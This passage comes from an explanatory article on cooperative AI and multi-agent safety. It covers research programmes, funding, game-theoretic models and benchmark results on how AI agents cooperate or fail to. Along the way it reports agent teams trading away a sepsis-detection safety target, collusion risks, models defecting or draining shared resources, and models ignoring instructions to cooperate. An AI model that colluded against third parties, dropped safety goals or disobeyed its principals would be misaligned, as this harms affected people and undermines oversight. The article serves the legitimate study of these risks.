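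The same four capabilities appear in the driving example. A car has to recognise that a pedestrian looking at a phone may not have seen it. It also has to warn the cars behind about debris on the road. Another driver may let it cross several lanes only if it can commit to not stopping halfway. A city might use AI to set a congestion charge that leaves drivers as a whole better off.

### Beside alignment

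Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as a vertical problem, between a machine and a principal whose wishes come first. They describe cooperation as a horizontal problem, between two or more principals whose preferences all count. Cooperative AI takes those preferences as given, so it largely leaves out the question of how to give a machine the right ones.

In these terms, successful alignment produces a pair with purely common interests, as in the assistance game, which is one extreme case of a cooperation problem. Dafoe and colleagues argue that alignment researchers concentrate on this case and so give relatively little attention to bargaining, trust, commitment and communication between parties who have reasons to mislead each other. They present alignment and cooperative AI as complements and think society needs both.

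The division between vertical and horizontal problems is less clear in practice. An assistant that negotiates for its principal has to know what the principal would give up for a deal, which is a vertical problem, and the other side may gain by finding out, which is a horizontal one. The division also doesn't easily fit the ARCHES category of one principal with several AI systems, where nobody's preferences conflict but the systems still have to work together.

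### The harmful uses of cooperative skill

People can cooperate at someone else's expense. Dafoe and colleagues mention criminals who use reputation systems on hidden websites, bidders who rig auctions, and pricing software that might keep prices high without an explicit agreement between sellers.

The capabilities that help agents cooperate can also be used to harm others. Understanding someone's preferences reveals their weaknesses, and an agent that learns to recognise honest messages may learn how to fake them. The ability to make commitments makes threats believable as well as promises, and the Center on Long-Term Risk was worried about such threats. Coercion can't simply be removed, because cooperation often depends on punishment. For example, a contract works partly because a court will penalise whoever breaks it.

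Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to make people better off. They give three reasons. First, cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, so any harm has to come from its effects on others. Second, gains in coercive skill may largely cancel out if everyone gets them, much as chess lessons for all players would not change who wins. Third, larger cooperative groups, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better through history than smaller parasitic ones.

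The chess comparison is the weakest part of this case. Dafoe and colleagues concede that it works best when coercion only moves wealth from one party to another. For destructive capabilities such as nuclear weapons, they rely on deterrence, which has to keep working. The hypothesis also assumes that the gains are widely shared, which the research doesn't guarantee. Dafoe and colleagues suggest favouring skills that help cooperation more than coercion. Contracts that need everyone's consent may be safer than commitments one party can make alone, and cheap talk may be safer than other channels because a listener can ignore it.

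### A comment in *Nature* and a foundation

In May 2021, Dafoe and five colleagues took the case to a wider audience with a comment in *Nature*, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". They pointed out that self-driving cars were getting better at handling the physical world but were still novices at coordinating with other cars and pedestrians. According to an excerpt on The Living Library, they blamed the field's "methodological individualism", its habit of studying one agent at a time. The University of Waterloo, where co-author Kate Larson works, summarised the remedy as more research on cooperative games, social norms and the tools that help people cooperate, done with social scientists.

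The comment also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, set up to fund this research. It began with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. The donor has since become Macroscopic Ventures, according to the entry *Cooperative AI Foundation* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Macroscopic Ventures gave around $30 million in grants in 2025, and the EA Forum lists both the foundation and the Center on Long-Term Risk among the donor's past grantees. Clifton is now a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures and a trustee of the foundation. The agenda about threats and DeepMind's broader programme therefore share a funder and some people, though the foundation describes its purpose in general terms, as improving the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of all.

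The foundation's first major grant was $500,000 for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, where Vincent Conitzer leads work on a game theory suited to autonomous AI agents. The original donor gave the lab another $3 million directly. The foundation has since funded research projects, workshops, seminars and early-career researchers. The third round of its doctoral fellowship, *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, offers each student $7,000 a year for computing and conferences and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, but no longer pays tuition or living costs.

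The Cooperative AI Foundation has also turned the warning about harmful uses into a funding policy. It wants to support what it calls *differential progress*, research that improves cooperation much more than it improves deception, manipulation or the ability to make threats. To apply that policy, it needs a way to measure cooperative skill, but the foundation says researchers have not yet fully worked out what that skill consists of.

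### Measuring cooperation

DeepMind researchers had started on the measurement problem with Melting Pot, a set of tests for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which Leibo and colleagues described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). A developer first trains a group of agents together in a simple simulated world, such as one where they harvest a shared resource. The test then puts some of them in the same world with agents they did not train with, which other researchers have trained to behave in particular ways. The score is the average reward that the developer's agents earn.

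The first version had more than 80 such scenarios, covering social dilemmas, reciprocity and the division of labour. When Leibo and colleagues tried standard training methods on them, they found weaknesses that had not shown up in training. Agents that have only met each other can learn habits that fail with strangers. The score is an imperfect measure of cooperation, because an agent can sometimes earn a high reward by exploiting the strangers.

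Concordia, a simulation library also from Google DeepMind, moved this kind of test from simulated worlds to language. Its agents are built on language models and describe their attempted actions in words. Another language model decides what happens, like the game master in a tabletop role-playing game. Entrants in a 2024 NeurIPS contest submitted agents that had to benefit both themselves and unfamiliar partners in situations ranging from haggling to collective action.

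Smith and colleagues analysed the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) and found that the agents were still well short of cooperating reliably in new situations, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Language models have improved a lot since 2024, so the results are better evidence of which parts of cooperation are difficult than of how well current systems manage them.

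### A taxonomy of failures

By 2025, the field was describing its work more in terms of risk. That February, the foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a long report by its research director, Lewis Hammond, and many co-authors. Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' incentives. In *miscoordination*, the agents share a goal but fail to cooperate. In *conflict*, they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In *collusion*, they cooperate, and their cooperation harms other people.

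The first category corresponds to the common-interest games in Open Problems, the second to its mixed-motive games, and the third to its warning about cooperation at others' expense. The categories depend on the agents' objectives rather than on how bad the result is, so each covers both trivial incidents and catastrophes.

Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors, any of which can contribute to more than one kind of failure:

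- *Information asymmetries* arise when some agents know things that others do not, which can lead to mistakes, deception or failed deals.
- *Network effects* allow a small change in one agent, or in who is connected to whom, to spread through the whole system.
- *Selection pressures* favour some agents over others during training and in the market, and the traits that win may be undesirable ones.
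- *Destabilising dynamics* occur when agents keep adapting to one another, producing feedback loops that nobody can easily predict.
- *Commitment problems* prevent agents from making promises that others can trust, though better commitment also makes threats more credible.
- *Emergent agency* means that a group of agents may develop goals or abilities that none of its members has alone.
- *Multi-agent security* covers the new ways in which attackers can exploit systems made of many agents, or use many agents to attack.

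The last two factors would matter even if no principals were in conflict. A single company running a hundred agents still needs to know what they can do together and how an intruder might compromise them.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested a case of this kind, with one task and several copies of the same model. Two of the four authors work at the AI company Anthropic, which made all five models they tested. In one experiment, a model had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible on the data provided, so the model had to choose which goal to favour.

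A team of one project manager and eight programmers gave up much more safety than a single agent did. With the strongest model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was only about 1 point. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the model's strength or its results as a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to agents that kept to their own part of the job and left the safety of the whole to someone else.

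### How much of the field is this?

Few published figures measure the share of AI safety research that concerns several agents. The closest is in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, for which Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They named multi-agent safety as one of three areas with few or no papers. They did not expect commercial incentives to do much to change that, which fits Critch's doubts about what the market would pay for. The count leaves out universities, where much of the multi-agent work takes place, and research that the companies kept private.

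One of those companies, Google DeepMind, has since put money into the subject. In June 2026, the foundation announced a research fund of up to $10 million in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic funder, and ARIA is a British government agency for ambitious research. Independent and academic researchers could apply for up to $300,000, or up to $1 million in a higher tier, with awards expected in the autumn. According to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), the call was launched because most safety evaluations still test models in isolation, while companies are about to release millions of agents that will negotiate and trade with one another.

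The sum is large by the field's standards, at two thirds of the foundation's original endowment, but smaller than the funding for alignment in general. Four months earlier, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) that a single programme, the Alignment Project, had over £27 million available for some 60 projects. That programme may include some multi-agent work, so the comparison is only rough. ARIA also has its own programme, Scaling Trust, which Google DeepMind describes as seeking new forms of coordination among agents. The programme has begun to support research, according to ARIA's *Funded projects* page.

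The fund has four priorities: realistic test environments, the behaviour of large networks of agents, systems that let agents prove their identity and keep commitments, and ways to monitor deployed agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects the market to solve some of these problems and wants to fund work on those the market will neglect. It acknowledges that a single actor still runs all the agents in most cases today, so researchers studying agents with many principals will have to rely heavily on simulated markets and organisations for now.

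## Can every AI system serve its own user and leave all users worse off?

This can happen, at least in theory, as with the two fishing companies that share a lake. If each company leaves its decision to an AI system that pursues only that company's profit, both systems fish hard, and each company earns 1 million instead of 3 million. Neither company can fault its own system, which did the best it could against the other.

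Hammond and colleagues claim in their report on multi-agent risks that aligning AI agents with different actors does not prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge.

### A test for interaction failures

Cases like this differ from ordinary alignment failures because the bad outcome could still occur if every AI system did as well for its own principal as it could, given what the others do. Such an outcome is an *interaction failure*, and aligning each system more closely with its own principal will not rule it out. If the outcome could not occur under that condition, at least one system must have done less well for its principal than it could have, and the single-agent picture already covers the case. The people harmed may be the principals or third parties. The distinction concerns only what is possible, so an interaction failure may be very unlikely and an ordinary alignment failure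 may be common.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two examples of agents that rationally pursue their principals' aims and together degrade a shared resource. In the first, a team of agents uses up the daily pool of credits that an organisation gives it for an online service. This could happen even if every agent was trying to help, because none of them could see what the others needed. Since they all work for the same organisation, this would be miscoordination rather than conflict. In the second, agents that trade energy or manage a power grid draw on the same reservoir. If they work for competing companies, each can serve its own company well while together they empty the reservoir.

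Something similar has already happened. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions that programs collecting training data for language models competed so aggressively to download material from small code-hosting websites that they knocked some of the sites offline. The programs were presumably doing roughly what their operators wanted, and the harm fell mainly on the websites and their visitors.

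Hammond and colleagues use a different rule, leaving out of their report any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. The two rules can give different results. An error that spreads from one faulty agent through a large network belongs in their report because it needs many agents, but it begins with a system that is not doing what its principal wants.

### Less partisan agents

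Now suppose each fishing company's system also gives weight to the other company's profit, counting a million earned by the other company as worth w times a million earned by its own. A system with w = 0 is completely partisan, and one with w = 1 is impartial.

If the other company holds back, the system values holding back at 3 + 3w and fishing hard at 5, so holding back is better when w > 2/3. If the other company fishes hard, the system values holding back at 5w and fishing hard at 1 + w, so holding back is better when w > 1/4. When w is above 2/3, both conditions are met, and holding back is the *dominant* choice, meaning it is better whatever the other company does.

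| Weight w in both systems | What the systems do | Companies' profits |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Both fish hard | 1, 1 |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | One fishes hard and the other holds back | 5, 0 or 0, 5 |
| Above 2/3 | Both hold back | 3, 3 |

A system with a weight above 2/3 serves its own company less well in one sense, because it would give up some of that company's profit for a rival's. Yet when both companies use such systems, both are richer than they would be with partisan ones. A weight between 1/4 and 2/3 is not enough to secure this gain for both companies, because each system then wants to do the opposite of what the other does, as in the game of Chicken, and one company ends up with nothing unless the systems choose at random.

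The companies' choice of system is another prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. Each company earns more with a partisan system, whichever kind the other uses. They could escape the dilemma if each could inspect the other's system and respond to what it found, as in program equilibrium.

### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) develops a general theory of such situations. A *delegation game* has several principals, each with one agent, and only the agents act. The game is defined by the agents' available strategies and two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for the principals. If the two sets differ, an outcome that is good for an agent may be bad for its principal.

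In their main example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 on the motorway and 2 on the beachfront, but if both take the same road, congestion lowers each car's score by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3. If they split up, they would average 4, with 6 for one and 2 for the other. The car on the beachfront would be worse off, but if they tossed a coin for the motorway, each could expect 4. The loser of the toss would still score higher by taking the motorway anyway, so the cars would need some way to keep to the result.

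Sourbut and colleagues distinguish *control*, which concerns one agent and its principal, from *cooperation*, which concerns all the agents together. For example, a self-driving car has a control problem if it takes the motorway when its passenger prefers the scenic route. They divide each into alignment and capability, giving four measures that run from 0 to 1.

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
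| **Control** | How similar are the agent's preferences to its principal's? | How close does the agent come to its best response to the others? |
| **Cooperation** | How similar are the agents' preferences to one another's? | How much better do the agents do than in their worst equilibrium? |

An agent's alignment with its principal is scored as 1 minus half the distance between their payoffs, after both sets of payoffs are rescaled so that the choice of units makes no difference. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. An agent's individual capability is the share of its attainable payoff that it gets, given what the other agents do.

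Collective capability is the most important measure for the test. Let E be the average payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium and M the highest average payoff possible. If every agent responds perfectly to the others, collective capability is the fraction of the distance from E to M that their average payoff covers. For the fishing companies, E is 1 and M is 3. Two faithful systems that fish hard score 1 for alignment with their principals and 1 for individual capability, but 0 for collective capability.

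The central theorem puts an upper limit on how far the principals fall short of their best average payoff. It adds up a term for misalignment between agents and principals, a term for the agents' individual mistakes, a term for poor cooperation, and a remainder. The remainder can arise when the agents' payoffs don't reflect how much is at stake for each principal. If the agents are faithful and competent, and their payoffs use the same scale as their principals', only the cooperation term is left:

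shortfall ≤ (1 − collective capability) × (M − E)

For the fishing companies this comes to (1 − 0) × (3 − 1) = 2, the amount each company loses. With one agent and one principal, a competent agent's only equilibrium payoff is the highest one available, so E equals M and the cooperation term disappears. A theory of one principal and one system can therefore omit it.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that the shortfall can be nearly as large as the game allows, even when control is perfect, in games with two players, two actions and a single equilibrium. For example, suppose each company earned 100 if both fished lightly and 1 if both fished hard. If only one fished hard, it would earn 101 and the other would earn 0. Each system would fish hard because that earns its company one more unit whatever the other does, and each company would earn 99 less than if both had fished lightly.

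Nearly identical preferences don't guarantee a good result either. In the *traveller's dilemma*, two players each name a whole number of dollars, from 2 up to some limit. If they name the same number, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that amount plus $2, and the other receives it minus $2. If the limit is 1,000, both players almost always prefer higher numbers. But each gains by going one below the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

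Differences between the agents' preferences can also limit what cooperation achieves. The less their preferences agree, the further M can fall below what everyone would get if each had its favourite outcome. Each fishing company would most like to earn 5, but no agreement can give 5 to both. On the scale that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, the companies' collective alignment is only about 0.08.

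These experiments used randomly generated games with about ten outcomes. The principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is fairly easy in small games. But random games are weak evidence of how often real situations resemble a prisoner's dilemma. Collective capability is also hard to measure in practice. An observer sees what the agents did but not what they could have achieved, and has to watch them act alone and together to tell individual skill from collective skill.

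### What an assistance game can describe

The assistance game can describe miscoordination between a human and a machine. In the paperclip example, the robot makes 90 staples for someone who would have been better off with a mixture of paperclips and staples.

An assistance game cannot describe a conflict between principals, because that would require a second reward. One could model each company and its system as a separate assistance game, with the other company as part of the environment. Each system fishes hard and earns its company as much as possible given the other company's behaviour, so both games end in complete success. The 2 million that each company loses does not appear in either game, because neither game contains a choice that both companies make together.

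Harm to third parties can disappear in a similar way. Suppose a village downstream also depends on the fish. The villagers can be part of the state of the world, but their losses count only as far as the company cares about them. The multi-principal version adds humans but no second robot, so it cannot describe a conflict between systems that serve different people.

### Can single-agent alignment absorb the problem?

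Single-agent alignment could cover all of these cases if humanity counted as the principal of every AI system. The fishing companies' systems would then share a goal and limit their catch, and a system that overfished would be misaligned in the ordinary sense. This removes conflicts between principals by definition.

But someone still has to decide how much each person's interests count. Sourbut and colleagues show that even agents that cooperate perfectly and are perfectly aligned with their own principals may not maximise the principals' total welfare, because the agents may give the principals different relative weights from those implied by the principals' own payoffs. The definition also gives companies no reason to buy such a system when a partisan one would earn them more. And several systems that all served humanity could still interfere with one another.

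Another reply is that each principal already wants to avoid the bad outcome. This is true of the fishing companies, since both prefer 3 to 1. A faithful system would therefore take any opportunity to secure mutual restraint. But it controls only one of the two companies' choices, and without a binding agreement, holding back alone is unprofitable even for a company that wants the fish to recover. The reply works without an agreement only if the principals care enough about each other, or object to their own part in the damage regardless of what anyone else does. It also doesn't cover harm to third parties whom no principal cares about.

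The shortfall could also come from a lack of capability rather than from misalignment, which fits Christiano's narrow definition of alignment. Sourbut and colleagues partly agree. They remark that agents in a true prisoner's dilemma can do nothing except defect, and that agents with better cooperative abilities would not be in one to begin with.

Suppose, for example, that the two systems can sign an enforceable contract under which a company that fishes hard while the other holds back must pay the other 3 million. Holding back then earns 3 million whatever the other company does, while fishing hard earns 2 million if the other holds back and 1 million if it doesn't, so two completely partisan systems would both hold back.

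This reply points to a real remedy, but the missing capability belongs to the pair and to whoever enforces the contract. Neither company could acquire it by improving its own system, which was already responding perfectly, and a developer testing each system alone would find nothing wrong. People disagree about whether capable, aligned systems would create the missing institutions for their principals.

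### Commons experiments: incompetence or conflict?

The theory describes ideal agents, and researchers have begun to test how actual language models behave in such situations. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of the same model share a resource for up to twelve months. In one version they fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double in number, up to the 100-ton limit. The five can take 10 tons each a month indefinitely, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake can no longer be fished. The other two versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories that pollute a river, use the same arithmetic.

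Of the fifteen models tested, GPT-4o did best, but it kept the resource from collapsing for the full year in only 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7, and most of the others never did. Several models usually destroyed the resource in the first month.

Most of these collapses look more like incompetence than loyal service to conflicting interests. Agents that emptied the lake in the first month got 20 tons each, when a year of careful fishing would have given them 120. Piatti and colleagues concluded that most models failed to work out the long-term effects of their actions. Survival improved when they added a sentence to the instructions, reproduced in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), warning that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than the sustainable amount. The warning states a fact without appealing to kindness, so part of the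 problem was that the agents had not considered that fact. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) similarly interprets overuse of a simulated energy supply as a self-defeating failure to coordinate rather than the classical tragedy of rational users.

A variation on GovSim comes closer to a conflict of interests. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a pattern for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average agent's total catch fell from 66 units to about 35. In some runs, though, the original agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

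### Do reasoning models contribute less?

Experiments in 2025 suggested that models that reason at length before answering do worse in the *public goods game*, a problem related to the one in GovSim. This would be unexpected if the weaker models in GovSim failed because they could not think ahead. In the public goods game, each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The pot grows by some factor and is split equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. The group earns the most if everyone gives everything, but each player earns more by keeping their own money.

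Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested models in a single-round game with groups of four. Each model either kept its money or gave it to a pot that doubled. The table shows how often each model gave in 100 trials.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96 | o1: 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100 | Flash Thinking: 2 |
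| DeepSeek | V3: 23 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99 | With extended thinking: 93 |

The models in some of these pairs may differ in more than their reasoning, so a test on GPT-4o alone is stronger evidence. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o work through fifteen reasoning steps before deciding, it gave 33% of the time, down from 96%.

They also ran the game for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, but the more o1 players a group had, the less it earned overall. Anyone choosing a model to play for them would face much the same temptation as the fishing companies.

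Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave the players a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a pot, which was multiplied by 1.6. Players could also join a group whose members could spend a token to raise a player's payoff by 1 or lower it by 3. The ordinary models contributed between 13.7 tokens (GPT-4o) and 18.7 (Llama 3.3 70B) on average. The reasoning models contributed less, between 5.4 (o1-mini) and 12.6 (o3-mini with high reasoning effort).

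The results for o3-mini complicate the paper's title. Its contributions rose with its reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. But its earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round to 37.0, less than the 40 that everyone would have earned by giving nothing and punishing nobody. More giving did not always leave the group better off, and this group was unusually willing to punish.

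Neither experiment fully matches the test for interaction failures. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave the models no goal, so their results show how models behave when no principal has given them one to pursue. In their game, giving is worthwhile only to a player that values every other player's payoff at more than 0.56 times its own. Models that gave generously may have had something like that concern for others, or they may have been imitating how people play such games.

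The contrast between reasoning and ordinary models has since become less clear. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, citing a 2026 experiment in which reasoning models responded better to incentives than chat models when players could build reputations. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, raises a related worry about devices from different makers, such as hospital monitors and ventilators that share a wireless channel. Each device must decide when to use the channel without information about its capacity or the number of other devices, so together they could overload it even if none tried to take more than its share.

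### Agents that know whom they serve

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the conditions of the test by instructing each model to maximise its own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. The older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers now train even ordinary models on examples of reasoning.

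The theory predicts this for agents that faithfully take their own users' side. Together, the models achieved only 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules around the games but kept the selfish instructions.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| No help | 7% |
| New partners each round, with a detailed history that includes their past partners | 23% |
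| New partners each round, with a simpler history | 32% |
| The same partner for several rounds | 59% |
| A mediator that acts for players who hand over their choice | 70% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% |

In theory, each of these arrangements can support full cooperation, although everyone defecting is also still an equilibrium. The large differences therefore come from the models rather than the games. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned most, cooperation rose to nearly 100% with repeated partners, mediators or contracts. Without any such arrangement, cooperation fell even further.

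Willis and colleagues studied that kind of switching in larger groups without such arrangements. They asked three models to write strategies for three games, some with a selfish attitude and some with a public-spirited one, and to turn each into code. They then simulated 512 users who copied the model and attitude of users who were doing better. In groups of 4, welfare settled at 65% of the possible range in the public goods game, 57% in a disaster-prevention game, and 91% in a shared-resource game. In groups of 64, it settled at 4%, 23% and 15%, respectively, and between 81% and 91% of users had chosen the selfish attitude.

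Small groups did better because some of them happened to contain only cooperative assistants, whose success others then copied. The assistants could not communicate or recognise one another, and users chose a product only for its payoff. Willis and colleagues present the results as an indication of risk rather than a forecast.

The most recent evidence shows that many models do not single-mindedly serve their own user. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave 40 units to each player in groups of six. Each group had to put 120 units into a pool over ten rounds, or a catastrophe would destroy everyone's remaining savings with probability p. Four of the five models tested contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when p was zero and there was no catastrophe to prevent, so contributing cost them money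 and helped nobody.

Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced this waste in most cases, but only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a fair share at high risk. Several models could identify the option with the higher payoff and still didn't choose it. This behavior may protect a group in a prisoner's dilemma, but it is poor evidence that faithful agents cooperate, because a model that wastes its principal's money isn't serving its principal well.

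Models can also fail to cooperate because they disobey their instructions. According to *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), some models withhold help even when they are told to cooperate and would lose nothing by helping, and more capable models sometimes cooperate less. This is a control problem, so ordinary alignment work could in principle fix it.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model on a group's results so that it would have the concern for others that partisan agents lack. In a public goods game without punishment, the model's average contribution reached 81% of its endowment after 100 training steps, fell to 31% by step 150 and ended at 50–53%. In another test, agents could keep their tokens, give them to their own team or put them into a pool that benefited all eight agents. The common pool never received more than 1% of the tokens.

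## How can AI systems that share a goal still fail together?

The fishing companies did badly because each could gain by catching more than its share. Systems that want exactly the same outcome have no such incentive, but they may still make incompatible choices. This is miscoordination, which Hammond and colleagues call the simplest kind of cooperation failure. Agents share a goal in this sense only if they succeed or fail together, as teammates do, so two agents that each want a prize for themselves are rivals.

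This problem is most likely to arise when one principal uses several agents, perhaps because parts of a job have to happen at the same time in different places. It can also arise between principals whose interests nearly coincide. For example, the passengers in two self-driving cars may each want to get ahead, but both care far more about not crashing.

### Two good conventions

Suppose two companies build self-driving cars for a new road with no rule about which side to use. Each company trains its cars in a simulator where every car runs that company's software. Company A's cars learn to keep left, and company B's learn to keep right. In the table, a passenger gets 1 if the cars pass safely and 0 if they collide.

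| | B's car keeps left | B's car keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A's car keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A's car keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

When two cars meet, both keeping left is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Suppose one company's cars keep left and another's keep right. In the simulator, each company's cars score 1 every time they meet each other, so neither company sees a fault to correct. But when a car from one company meets a car from the other, they crash.

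If each training run is equally likely to settle on either of two conventions, two independently trained systems will adopt different ones half the time. With k equally likely conventions, the chance of a mismatch is 1 − 1/k, or 90% for ten conventions. If there are two conventions and one has probability p, the chance is 2p(1 − p), which is still 18% when p is 0.9. Full agreement also becomes less likely as more companies join. Ten companies choosing between two conventions at random would all pick the same one with probability 1/512.

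Whether the crash is an interaction failure depends on whether we judge each car in hindsight or by what it could know when it chose a side. In hindsight, it isn't one, because either car would have been safe on the other side and so could have done better for its passenger. But suppose half the cars on the road keep left, half keep right and nobody can tell them apart. A car then crashes in half its meetings whichever side it uses, so no car can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Judged by what each car could know, the crash is an interaction failure.

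This problem is much easier to fix than the fishing companies' problem. One car can announce its side and the other can follow, because neither gains by lying or by breaking the agreement. If the passengers preferred different sides, the cars would also have to bargain. This works only if the cars detect that they need to communicate and have time to do so.

Hammond and colleagues set up a similar case with two copies of GPT-3.5, an old language model. They trained one on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the specialised pair failed in 31. The design made this result likely, but it clearly illustrates how training each system correctly can make the pair perform worse.

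### Who described the problem first?

Economists and computer scientists knew about miscoordination long before 2020. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked where two people who have lost each other in New York should go to meet. Any place works if both choose it, so they have to rely on shared knowledge that makes one place stand out.

In computer science, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz were studying how to design norms for artificial agents by 1992, and Craig Boutilier wrote about coordination among agents with a common goal in 1996. In 2010, Peter Stone, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues proposed the problem of *ad hoc teamwork*, which is to build an agent that can join a team it has never practised with, such as a robot joining an unfamiliar football team. The researchers who criticised single-agent alignment in 2020 therefore added an established problem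 to their accounts of risk.

### Why self-play produces arbitrary conventions

In *self-play*, a program controls every player in a game and learns from the results. This method suits two-player games of pure conflict, where some strategies are safe against any opponent. When players share a goal, a strategy may work only if the others follow the same convention. For example, a driver who keeps left passes oncoming cars safely only if they also keep left.

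Chance determines which convention emerges. Early in training, the cars drive on either side almost at random. If they happen to drive on the left slightly more often, keeping left works slightly better, so training makes it more common, which increases its advantage. Another training run can end with the cars keeping right.

More complicated games allow much stranger conventions. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colour or number. They score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of agents that use the hint "blue" to tell a partner to play the leftmost card. This works well between agents that trained together, but a new partner would think the hint was about blue cards.

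*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and Ho, 2019) showed that such habits also cause trouble with people. It used a simple environment based on the video game Overcooked, in which players cook together in a shared kitchen. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with a computer model of a human player, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that model. They also did worse when paired with real people, though the difference was smaller. The better agents gained mainly by adapting to what their human partner did.

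### Other-Play

A year later, in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) looked for a training method that would avoid arbitrary conventions without any data about the partner. *Zero-shot coordination* means working well with a new partner at the first attempt.

Their method uses the symmetries of a game, which are the ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. Swapping the colours of all the cards in Hanabi is one. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected score when the players follow policies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises the average of

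J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all the relabellings φ. In practice, each player sees a differently shuffled version of the game during training, so a rule such as "blue means play the leftmost card" stops working.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they score only if they pull the same one. A match scores 1 on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and score 1 in training, but a stranger has a 1 in 9 chance of choosing the same lever, for an expected score of about 0.11. Other-Play agents choose the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

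Other-Play wouldn't help the cars in the driving example. The two sides of the road are exact mirror images, so every choice still has an expected score of 1/2. The method helps only when agents can pick some option, such as a lever that stands out, without making an arbitrary choice.

Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with each method, varying the network design and the random starting point. They then compared how well each agent scored when paired with itself and when paired with the other eleven.

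| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
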